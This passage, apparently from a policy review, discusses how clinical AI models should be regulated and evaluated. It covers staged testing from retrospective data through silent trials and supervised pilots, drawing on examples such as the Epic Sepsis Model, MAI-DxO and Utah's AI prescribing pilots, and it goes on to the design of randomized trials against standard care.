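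The providers have a strong case when the fault is in the model, since a hospital usually cannot inspect the model's training data or rerun its tests. Their case is weaker when a hospital chooses a poor alert threshold or has nobody available to respond to alerts. The FDA has asked how makers, clinicians and institutions should divide the work of monitoring, and the systems view implies that hospitals would have to do part of it.

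Another disagreement concerns products for patients. The FDA is considering whether they carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes presuming that they do, and points out that a tool that prepares a patient for a later appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The grid could rate the first tool as less directive and still account for the risk that a patient may miss its errors.

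### Which drug-style duties survive under each model

| Duty | Drug category | Device law across the life cycle | Competency assessment | Systems view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in stages | Required by law, perhaps with different phases | Largely the maker's choice | Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation | Also needs tests in working hospitals |
| Randomized trial against standard care | Usual | Rare under 510(k) | Possible, but not always required | The most direct way to measure the system's effect |
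| Review of changes | A new application for each version | Only for significant changes outside an approved plan | Repeated benchmarks, and FDA review of some changes | Also after major changes in staffing or workflow |
| Reporting of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a larger part for hospitals |
| Recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a single site may also have to stop |

Adverse-event reporting and recalls would apply whether a model is treated as a drug, a device or a clinician, because device law already includes both. Whether a randomized trial is required depends far more on that choice, but Congress would not have to classify models as drugs to require one. The FDA can already move a type of device into Class III and could ask for a randomized trial as part of the clinical evidence for that class. Reviewers with software experience would then stay in charge, and makers could still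 use change control plans for routine updates.

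## Testing a model in stages before a randomized trial

A randomized trial is expensive and exposes patients to whatever faults the product still has. Drug makers therefore use the early phases to discard candidates that are toxic or don't work. Developers of clinical models can similarly start by testing a model on data from past patients at their own hospitals, then on data from other hospitals and later years. They can then run a silent trial, in which the model processes live data but staff don't see its output. After that, a few clinicians use the model under supervision. Finally, a comparative trial measures whether patients do better with the model than with standard care.

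Few models reach the later stages of testing. Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical deployment environments*, cite a review of nearly 2,000 publications on machine learning in health care. Fewer than ten of the studies had tried a model prospectively in practice.

### Three schemes modelled on drug phases

Park, Jackson and colleagues, who all worked for IBM, proposed phases 0 to 4 in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020) and compared them with the phases for drugs and devices. Harris and colleagues, at University College London and its hospital, drew their own parallel with drug phases while describing five "pillars" that a hospital needs to develop and run models. In *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), Saini, Jassar and colleagues adapted IDEAL, a sequence of stages for evaluating new surgical techniques, into IDEAL-AI.

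| Test | Park and colleagues | Harris and colleagues | IDEAL-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients, developers' own hospitals | Phase 0 | Pre-clinical | Idea and Development |
| Past patients, other hospitals and later dates | Phases 1 and 2 | Pre-clinical | Development, repeated as more sites join |
| Silent trial | No separate stage | Closest to phase 1 | Development, before live use |
| Small supervised live use | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Exploration |
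| Comparative trial | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Assessment |
| Monitoring in routine use | Phase 4 | Continuous evaluation | Long-term study |

The schemes differ most in how firmly they separate the stages. Harris and colleagues want developers to build and adjust a model inside the hospital, alongside the clinicians who will use it, merging steps that drug makers keep apart. They argue that the comparison with drugs fails at the evaluation stage, because a model has no fixed active ingredient and nobody can declare it permanently effective based on results from one hospital at one time. Saini and colleagues separate development on stored data from live use, to prevent broad clinical claims based on stored data alone, and they require a locked version of the model for the comparative trial.

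Each approach suits a different kind of developer. A hospital that builds a tool to manage its own beds gains little from proving that the tool works elsewhere. A company that sells a sepsis alert to hundreds of hospitals needs firmer separation between stages, because a team that keeps adjusting a model during a test gets results for a version that no longer exists. The FDA's proposal for benchmarking and clinical confirmation overlaps with these stages but does not set an order.

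### Past patients from the developers' own hospitals

Tests on stored records show whether the data contain enough information to predict the outcome at all. Park and colleagues would begin by checking the records for wrong entries, missing values, unrepresentative patients and outdated practice. The developers then hold back some of the patients from training and use them to measure several things:

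- Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 20 percent risk, about 20 in 100 should develop the condition.
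- The alert rate is the share of patients the model flags at a given threshold.
- Failures by patient group show whether errors are concentrated in, for example, older patients or those scanned on one type of machine.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it predicted twice the true risk for every patient, it would still rank them correctly, so its AUC would not change. But a doctor who meant to treat patients with a risk above 20 percent would end up treating everyone whose true risk was above 10 percent.

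Saini and colleagues give the example of a program that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans to help surgeons plan an operation. Developers commonly score such programs with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (program's volume + expert's volume)

The score is 1 when the two outlines match exactly. A program could score 0.95 and still draw the edge of the tumour through tissue that the patient needs for speech. Saini and colleagues therefore want developers to decide, before tuning the program, which boundary errors are unacceptable and what scores it must reach to move to the next stage. They add that research on these programs often stops at this stage despite high scores.

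Tests on stored records put patients' privacy at some risk but do not affect their care. Developers should stop if the model misses the thresholds they set in advance, or if it does no better than a simple rule the hospital already uses. They should also stop if the model's accuracy depends on an input that would not exist at the time of prediction, such as a diagnosis code staff enter after discharge.

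### Other hospitals and later dates

A model may have learned practices specific to the hospitals that supplied its data, such as which patients get a particular test. Testing it at other hospitals reveals this problem, and testing it on later patients from the original hospitals shows whether it still works after changes in equipment and practice. The developers lock the model first, then repeat the same measurements and report each site's results separately, since a good average can hide one hospital where the model fails.

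A bad result does not always end the project. If the model ranks patients well at a new hospital but overstates their risk, the developers can often correct its estimates using local data. If it no longer ranks them well, the developers have to retrain it, which produces a new model that they must test from the first stage. Patients still face no direct risk, because the model doesn't influence their treatment.

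### Silent trials

A silent trial tests whether a model can produce a usable score from live hospital data in time for someone to act on it. Live records are less tidy than stored ones. In a research data set, a blood test carries the time at which a nurse drew the sample, but a model running on the ward cannot use the result until the laboratory releases it. Messages between hospital computers can also arrive late or out of order.

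Harris and colleagues describe a system at their hospital that copies each message between the hospital's computers into a separate database. Developers can run a model on that database within the hospital without touching the records system that staff rely on. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) lists what has to be ready for each stage. A silent trial needs the model and a working supply of live data, but the screen that clinicians will see is not needed until the pilot.

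The developers measure calibration and discrimination again. They also measure how often the model fails to return a score, how many alerts staff would receive per shift, and how long before the clinical diagnosis each alert comes. The project should stop if there are too many alerts for the available staff, or if alerts usually come after a doctor has begun treatment.

In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the model's scores, so patients get their usual care. The organizers still need a rule for what researchers should do when a score suggests that a patient is in danger. Reviewing scores only after patients go home avoids this dilemma but gives up the chance to help them. Silent trials also cannot measure how clinicians respond to the scores, and those responses change the data. If nurses act on a sepsis alert and prevent the sepsis, the correct warning will look like a false alarm in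 the records.

### What the Epic Sepsis Model missed

Epic developed its sepsis alert on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was an outside evaluation of the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information.

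Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with alerts, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. A hospital that admits 500 patients a week would have about 90 patients with alerts, and about 80 of them would not have sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

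Testing the model at one more hospital would have revealed its low AUC, and running it for a few weeks without showing staff its alerts would have revealed how many it produced. Hospitals that skipped these steps lost staff time as a result. We don't know whether patients were harmed, because the Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy and not patient outcomes.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Casey Ross reported in STAT that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, and had changed its definition of when sepsis begins. The revised model also relied less on antibiotic orders, which could raise the score because a doctor already suspected infection. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has a slightly different model that needs its own silent trial.

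In a later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues showed how much the timing of predictions matters. They used hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, and therefore the original version of the model. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but about 0.5, no better than guessing, for those made before staff had started to test for or treat the infection.

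### Simulated patients and MAI-DxO

Developers can also test a model on invented or reconstructed patients, which is the only practical way to see how it questions a patient and chooses tests without exposing real patients to it. The most prominent example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft described in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It directs general-purpose language models to act like a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

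The main test of MAI-DxO used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the system had to ask for each piece of information. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the 2025 version of the benchmark, which scores both the diagnosis and the spending on tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

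The gap between MAI-DxO and doctors depends partly on how much help the doctors are allowed. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues solved 19.9 percent of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the 2026 study, doctors without references solved 22 percent, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The same report notes that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and neither took part in the comparison.

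These results are good evidence that the system can gather information and reach a diagnosis from it. A simulation also gives every version of a system the same cases, so it is useful for choosing between versions. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the underlying language model, so a hospital would need to know which model a system uses before buying it.

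But simulated patients answer clearly and don't forget their medicines. Journal cases are unusual and have a known diagnosis, so they cannot show how many needless tests the system would order for ordinary headaches. A doctor who saw the system's advice might also ignore it, or follow it when it was wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The good score does justify testing the system on real patients, though a poor one would have been reason enough to stop. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors. The study will be a silent trial if the doctors treating the patients do not see the recommendations.

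### Supervised use by a few clinicians

Small-scale live use is the first stage at which a model can change what happens to a patient. This stage shows whether clinicians understand the output, whether the model fits into their work and whether their decisions improve. Because a model works only through its users, Harris and colleagues would recruit five to ten clinicians, whereas a phase 2 drug trial recruits patients. Park and colleagues stress that studies should compare clinicians who have the model with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing clinicians with the model alone.

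In the brain tumour example, Saini and colleagues would measure how long surgeons and radiologists take to approve an outline, count how often they correct or reject it, and record changes to the surgical plan and any adverse events. They would also interview the staff. DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for early live studies, covers this stage.

If clinicians rarely reject the model's output, the model may be nearly always right, or busy clinicians may have stopped checking it. Researchers can tell the difference by asking clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the output. If clinicians often abandon a correct judgment for a wrong output, the project should stop until the developers have changed how the model presents its advice. A single error that could have killed a patient should also stop the project, unless the developers can show that they have removed the cause.

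### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

A company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026 that exposes patients step by step. Its AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
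2. The system then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Similarly, researchers in a phase 1 drug trial raise the dose only after patients have tolerated a lower one. Nolla also limits what can go wrong. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, offers no oral medicines and excludes severe acne. It chooses from treatments approved in advance, using facial photographs and structured clinical data.

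Suppose that the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients. A standard calculation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If each patient has an independent probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3 percent with 100 patients and 0.6 percent with 500. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the physicians would need about 3,000 patients without a serious error.

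Seeing no serious errors in 100 patients is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the true rate were 1 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of this result. The result also doesn't rule out a rate just under 3 percent, which would mean almost 300 serious errors among 10,000 patients. That is tolerable only if "serious" means something like a bad rash, so this result would not justify letting a system prescribe chemotherapy. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices every serious error. If physicians caught only half of them, the upper limit on the error rate would double to about 6 percent. A physician who only approved the prescription would not see a reaction that develops two weeks after treatment begins.

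Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they might disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. Two doctors can reasonably choose different acne creams, so someone has to separate differences in preference from real errors before the agreement rate is very informative.

Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur but poor at catching rare ones. In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which can rule out a serious error rate above 1.2 percent for that class, and about 10 percent of later renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If 10,000 later renewals contained ten serious errors, the sample would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all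 ten.

The Doctronic pilot also caused a dispute over who should approve such tests. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter objecting to it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. Nolla consulted the medical board before launching.

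The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends certain state rules for Nolla for 12 months. Under the agreement, the suspension is not an endorsement, and the company may not exclude liability for harm in its terms of service. But a state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether the product is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission first.

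The pilot can show how often physicians disagree with the system, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have with a dermatologist or without treatment. The company mainly argues that the service reaches people who would otherwise get no care, and only a comparison with such people could test that argument.

### Deciding when a model is ready for a comparative trial

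Utah's stages end after a set number of patients. Saini and colleagues reject fixed sample sizes for the stages of IDEAL-AI. In surgery, the number of patients operated on gives some indication of how mature a procedure is. A model may have been trained on millions of stored records before it influences any decision, so counting patients the same way would make it look far more mature than it is. They argue that sample size should depend on the intended use, how common the condition is, how precise the answer must be, and how varied the patients, hospitals and scanners are.

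No single sample size could suit every study of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of cases and researchers want to estimate this figure to within 5 percentage points. They need about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 patients with the condition. If half the patients have it, the study needs about 490 patients in total. If 5 percent have it, as might be true of sepsis on a general ward, the study needs about 4,900. To get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of those patients, it needs about 49,000.

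A regulator that accepts the argument against fixed sample sizes leaves developers free to choose small ones. It could still require them to state the error rate they intend to rule out, calculate the sample size from that rate, and register both before the stage begins.

Developers should lock the model and choose its threshold before the comparative trial. Patients in that trial face the model's full effects, including how its errors affect clinicians who have come to trust it. Park and colleagues would use intermediate results from the pilot, such as how often doctors followed treatment guidelines, to justify a large trial and estimate how many patients it needs. If clinicians in the pilot made the same decisions with the model as without it, there is no reason to expect better patient outcomes, and the developers can save the cost of the trial. Park and colleagues also recommend that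 somebody other than the developers run the later stages.

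## Designing a randomized trial against standard care

If clinicians change their decisions in a pilot, the model has some effect, but it may not help patients. A randomized trial against standard care can test whether it does, but researchers first have to decide whether a trial is necessary.

### When a model needs a trial

A trial is more warranted the more harm a wrong output could do and the more closely care follows the output. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* contrasts a measurement aid, whose results a pathologist reviews, with an autonomous system that rules out molecular testing of a tumour. The pathologist can correct a wrong measurement, but if the autonomous system wrongly rules out a test, the patient may never get a drug that would have worked, and the error may go unnoticed.

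A trial is also more useful when a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it benefits patients. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes a simulated case in which a more accurate model led to worse patient outcomes. The earlier example of two alert thresholds, with 50 cases of sepsis among 1,000 patients, shows how this can happen. At the high threshold, the model was right about 920 patients because it raised few false alarms. At the low threshold, it was right about only 695 but found 15 more patients with sepsis. If early treatment saves lives and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, the low threshold is better for patients, even though it is less accurate.

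In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) would require a trial before use for new or high-risk models with no established benefit. They would accept monitoring alone for low-risk models that have performed consistently on outside data. By this standard, a sepsis alert needs a trial, but a reviewed measurement aid usually doesn't. Trials should measure patient outcomes rather than rely on changes in clinicians' behaviour. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but that the evidence that they change patient outcomes is much weaker.

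### Cost and time

Fosset and colleagues consider conventional trials a poor fit for clinical models. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the maker may have replaced the model. They add that a trial under way in 2016, when international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, would have been hopelessly confounded.

The objection that models get replaced is serious, but the objection that definitions change is weaker. New guidelines reach both arms of a randomized trial at the same time, and protecting against such outside changes is one of the main reasons to have a control group. Whether a patient has died also does not depend on how doctors define sepsis, so the researchers would only have to keep their enrollment rule fixed.

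Cost is less of an obstacle than the prices of drug trials suggest. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* reports published medians of $19 million to $200 million for a single phase 3 drug trial. *Tolerating bad health research* gives a median of $41,413 per participant for the main trials behind new US drugs, and about £2,987 for publicly funded trials in the UK. *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* (Gotham, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used one sponsor's accounts and found a cost of €61,460 per patient.

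Trials of models that read medical images can be far cheaper. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, has £11 million of government money for nearly 700,000 women, or about £16 each, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025). UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes PRISM, a US trial that will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms, at a cost of at most about $80 per mammogram. The women in both trials come for screening anyway, and the clinics already record who is recalled and who has cancer. A trial that had to employ staff to visit patients at home would cost much more.

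EDITH will be slow, however. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), schedules it from August 2025 to July 2029, with enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. Some of the most informative results will come even later.

### Stepped-wedge, rapid and before-and-after designs

A hospital group that intends to install a model at every site may refuse to leave half of them without it. It can instead run a stepped-wedge trial, in which all sites start with standard care and switch to the model a few at a time, in random order, until all have it. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that this design is more efficient than a simple comparison of two groups of sites because each site serves partly as its own comparison.

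Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, recommend the stepped wedge design where staff can't easily withdraw the new practice or where a policy will go ahead whatever the trial finds. Their example has 50 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Five units switch to the new practice every two months, so the trial lasts 22 months and includes about 24,750 ventilated patients. It would have an 82 percent chance of detecting a 2.7 percentage point fall in the death rate from 23 percent.

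In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the data on standard care come from early months and most of the data on the model from late ones, so any other improvement in care can look like an effect of the model. The protocol *Re-Purposing the Ordering of Routine Laboratory Tests in Hospitalized Medical Patients (RePORT)* lists this as a notable limitation of its own trial. Analysts can adjust for trends over time, but the estimated effect then depends on whether they have described the trend correctly. By the end, no site remains on standard care for a long-term comparison, and a harmful model will have reached every hospital unless somebody halts the rollout.

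Researchers can also save time by having the hospital's record system randomize patients. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tried this at UCLA's hospitals with a simple warning against repeating a diabetes blood test within 30 days. When a doctor began to order the test, the software enrolled the patient and randomly showed or withheld the warning. It enrolled 333 patients in three months. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the warning group and 104 for the 161 in the other group. Installing the software and setting up this trial took about 340 hours of staff time.

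In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (2021), Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues tested the wording of alerts at NYU Langone Health in cycles of about four to six weeks. They compared alerts that gave financial, medical or regulatory reasons for counselling smokers, and found no significant difference in how often doctors acted on them.

Such tests are quick partly because they measure something immediate, such as a click or an order. A few hundred patients are enough to detect a drop in orders from 65 to 10 percent, but far too few to detect a drop in deaths from 15 to 13 percent. The results also come from a single hospital or group, and the staff who can run such tests are scarce. *Building to learn* reports that one hospital unit for rapid trials chose 8 of 51 proposals over 14 months and had carried out 5 of them.

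The randomizing software itself causes none of these limits. A London feasibility trial, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, used the record system and routine care to screen patients, obtain consent, randomize them and collect outcomes, without a dedicated research team. If many hospitals shared such a system, they could run a trial for a year and count deaths as an outcome.

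Hospitals often use before-and-after comparisons because they need no randomization. Sarkisian and colleagues distrust these comparisons because results may already have been improving for other reasons, or may return to normal after an unusually bad period (regression to the mean). A hospital that buys a sepsis alert after a year with unusually many deaths will probably have fewer the next year even if the alert does nothing.

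The NYU team used a before-and-after comparison for one change. Its flu-vaccine alert was appearing 23 times per patient per day, largely because nurses could dismiss it without dealing with it. The team removed the dismiss button, and the number fell to 8.4. It did not randomize the change because it believed the new version was clearly better. The comparison is convincing for the number of alerts, since little else could have cut it by 64 percent, but it is much weaker evidence of any effect on patients. Vaccination at discharge was 90.8 percent in the round before the change and 87.7 percent after it, but the two periods covered different months, so the comparison can't show whether the new alert affected vaccination.

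### Specifying what the trial tests

A trial tests the model version together with its threshold, the way staff see the output and what they must do about it. For a sepsis alert, the protocol might specify that version 3.1 alerts a nurse's phone when predicted risk reaches 10 percent, and that the nurse must examine the patient within 30 minutes. If the protocol doesn't specify the response, each hospital will choose its own, and the trial will measure the average effect of several different interventions.

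The alert threshold needs particular care because a trial provides no direct evidence about lower thresholds. Chen and Oberst point out that a hospital that lowers the threshold after the trial will raise alerts for patients who never triggered one during the trial. Nobody knows how such patients fare after an alert.

The EDITH trial will test two interventions that use the same kind of model. In one arm, the AI reads each mammogram after a human expert to look for cancers the expert may have missed. In the other, the AI reads first and sorts the mammograms by risk. One expert then reads each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, all knowing the AI's result. The trial will compare each arm with standard care separately, so its results could support one way of using AI and count against the other.

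The protocol must also specify what happens when the model fails. EDITH's AI can't read some mammograms, for example those of women with breast implants. These women will get standard care, but the researchers will count them in the arm they were randomly assigned to, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates what a screening service would gain by adopting the AI, including the cases where it fails. If the researchers dropped these women from the AI arms only, they would no longer be comparing similar groups.

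*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that researchers state in advance the step through which they expect the model to help, and then measure it. For a sepsis alert, that step would be giving antibiotics earlier. If deaths do not fall, the times when nurses saw the alert and patients got their first dose show where the process failed.

### Choosing the comparison group

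Standard care differs between countries, and a trial's result depends on which version the control group receives. In EDITH, two experts read each mammogram in the control group, as is usual in the UK. In PRISM, one radiologist reads each mammogram with or without AI. A model could improve on a single reader but add nothing to a pair of readers, so neither trial can replace the other. Many US hospitals already have a sepsis alert, so a new one there has to do better than the existing alert.

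Comparable patients are hard to find in the two arms because alerts prompt doctors to run more tests, which turn up milder cases of sepsis. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis would then fall in the alert arm even if the alert saved nobody. Researchers can avoid this by running the model silently in the control arm and comparing all patients whose score crossed the threshold, whether or not staff saw an alert.

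This solution raises an ethical problem, because the control arm's computers will hold warnings that nobody acts on. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that hidden predictions make it harder to apply two usual requirements of trials: informed consent and equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which arm is better. There is real uncertainty about an untested alert, since its false alarms may do as much harm as its correct warnings do good. Hiding the alerts becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that they help.

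Trials have handled consent in different ways. In EDITH, women learn about the study from their screening invitation and can opt out. UCLA's ethics board ruled that the trial of the blood-test warning was not human-subjects research and did not need its approval. A trial with death as its outcome would be unlikely to get the same ruling.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomizing individual patients requires the fewest participants, but the same doctor then treats patients in both arms. A doctor who has learned from the alerts to look for early sepsis may treat control patients differently too. This contamination hides part of the model's effect. If a fifth of the control patients benefited as much as patients in the alert arm, a true fall in deaths of 2 percentage points would appear as 1.6 points. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square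 of the difference, so the trial would need about 56 percent more patients.

Cluster randomization reduces contamination by assigning whole groups, such as wards or hospitals, to the same arm. The RePORT protocol acknowledges that some contamination may remain, since doctors and trainees can work at several hospitals in the same trial. EDITH uses a smaller cluster, the clinic day, so all women screened at a clinic on the same day go through the same reading process. But every centre runs all three arms, so its readers will still work both with and without AI.

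The UCLA team considered randomizing doctors but randomized patients instead, which was reasonable for a three-month test of a rare event. The team expected little contamination, and only 25 of 249 doctors and other providers saw patients in both arms. In a sepsis-alert trial that randomized patients, however, a nurse on a busy ward would see patients from both arms every day.

### How trust and alert load change the effect

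Contamination changes how doctors treat control patients. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a trial's design can also change how doctors respond to the model. Analysts usually assume that showing the model's output for one patient does not affect decisions about another. That assumption fails if a doctor's response to an alert depends on the alerts that came before it.

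Raji and Liu write J for the probability that a person follows the model when it disagrees with their own judgment. J starts from a baseline b and changes with experience, and a measures how strongly. They consider three influences separately:

- Exposure: J = b + a × (share of cases so far in which the person saw the model's output). People like to handle all their cases in the same way, so a doctor who sees a score only now and then may ignore it.
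- Alert load: J = b − a × (share of cases so far in which the person saw a high-risk alert). Staff can respond to only so many alerts.
- Trust: J = b − a × (share of cases so far in which the person saw the model make a mistake).

A trial can randomize patients, so that each doctor sees the model's output for half of their patients, or randomize doctors, so that half of them see it for every patient and the rest never do. The model's effect on decisions is J times the gap between the share of patients the model would treat and the share the doctors would treat unaided. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.2, b = 0.5, a = 0.4 and a model that raises an alert for half of all patients.

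| What influences the response | Extra patients treated per 100, randomizing patients | Extra patients treated per 100, randomizing doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 14 in 100 | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 18 in 100 |
| Alert load | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 8 in 100 | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 6 in 100 |

A hospital that buys the model will normally use it for every patient, so it should expect results closer to those in the right-hand column. Randomizing patients therefore underestimates the model's effect if exposure matters most and overestimates it if alert load matters most. The model's mistakes also bias the estimate upward, because doctors who see its output for only half their patients see only half its mistakes.

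Raji and Liu tested these ideas on data from a Wisconsin court, where a judge saw a defendant's risk score only in even-numbered cases. They divided the cases among simulated judges who followed the formulas. Changing how the cases were divided altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. An earlier analysis of the real trial had found no significant influence of one case on another. Raji and Liu argue that its test could not have detected this kind of influence, because it only reshuffled the order of cases and left the judge's average exposure unchanged.

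The simulation shows how large the distortion would be if people behaved according to its formulas, but it can't test whether they do. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence on overload is mixed, since some researchers have found that people under pressure rely on a model too much. Nobody has yet run a hospital trial designed to measure these effects.

Researchers can randomize clinicians or wards where they expect exposure to the model to have a strong effect, if there are many clinicians or wards to randomize. With only two doctors, a difference between the arms might just be a difference between the doctors. Researchers should run the trial at the alert threshold that hospitals will use, because staff might cooperate more if the trial produces fewer alerts than the product will later. They can also track how often staff follow the model each week to see whether the rate falls. PRISM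 will survey radiologists about their trust in the AI and whether they rely on it too much or too little, according to UCLA Health.

### Blinding and the choice of outcome

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. Staff have to see a model's alert to act on it, so they can't be blinded to it. UCLA came close to blinding its doctors by not telling them about the study, so those who saw the warning did not know that it was part of a trial or that other patients' doctors saw no warning.

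Blinding matters most for the people who judge the outcome. A reviewer who knows that a patient was in the alert arm may be more likely to conclude that the patient had sepsis. Knowing the arm matters least when the outcome is death. Reviewers can work from records with all mention of the alert removed, and it helps if they have no stake in the product. In a Kenyan trial of an AI tool for primary care, research assistants independent of the health-care organization that used the tool did the follow-up assessments (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

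Deaths are a better outcome for a sepsis trial than time to antibiotics, partly because an alert can shorten that time just by making doctors prescribe antibiotics to everyone. Measuring deaths takes longer and needs more patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* asks for trials large enough to detect a change in deaths, or in deaths and organ failure combined. It also asks researchers to report harms as rigorously as benefits. For a sepsis alert, those harms would include antibiotics given to patients without an infection.

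Death is a less practical outcome for breast screening, where few women will die of breast cancer during the study. EDITH's main outcomes are the share of women found to have cancer and the share recalled for more tests. Because the cancer detection rate is only a surrogate endpoint, the researchers will also count interval cancers, which appear after a clear screen and before the next one. If the AI finds cancers that matter, fewer should appear between screens. That count takes about three years, so the main analysis will not include it. A health service that adopts AI based on the main analysis should be ready to reconsider when the interval cancer results arrive.

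### Superiority, non-inferiority and subgroups

A superiority trial tests whether the model is better than standard care. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is no worse than standard care by more than a margin fixed in advance, which is the right test if the benefit lies elsewhere, such as in freeing up radiologists. EDITH tests for superiority in cancer detection, where the researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, in line with the difference in Sweden's MASAI trial. It also tests for non-inferiority in how many women are recalled for further tests, with a margin of two extra recalls per 1,000.

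The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so one extra cancer found per 1,000 women would mean 2,100 more cancers found, and two extra recalls per 1,000 would mean 4,200 more women called back. Researchers and public representatives agreed on the recall margin together. That makes sense, because choosing the margin means deciding how much worry and testing is acceptable in return for the benefit, which takes more than statistics.

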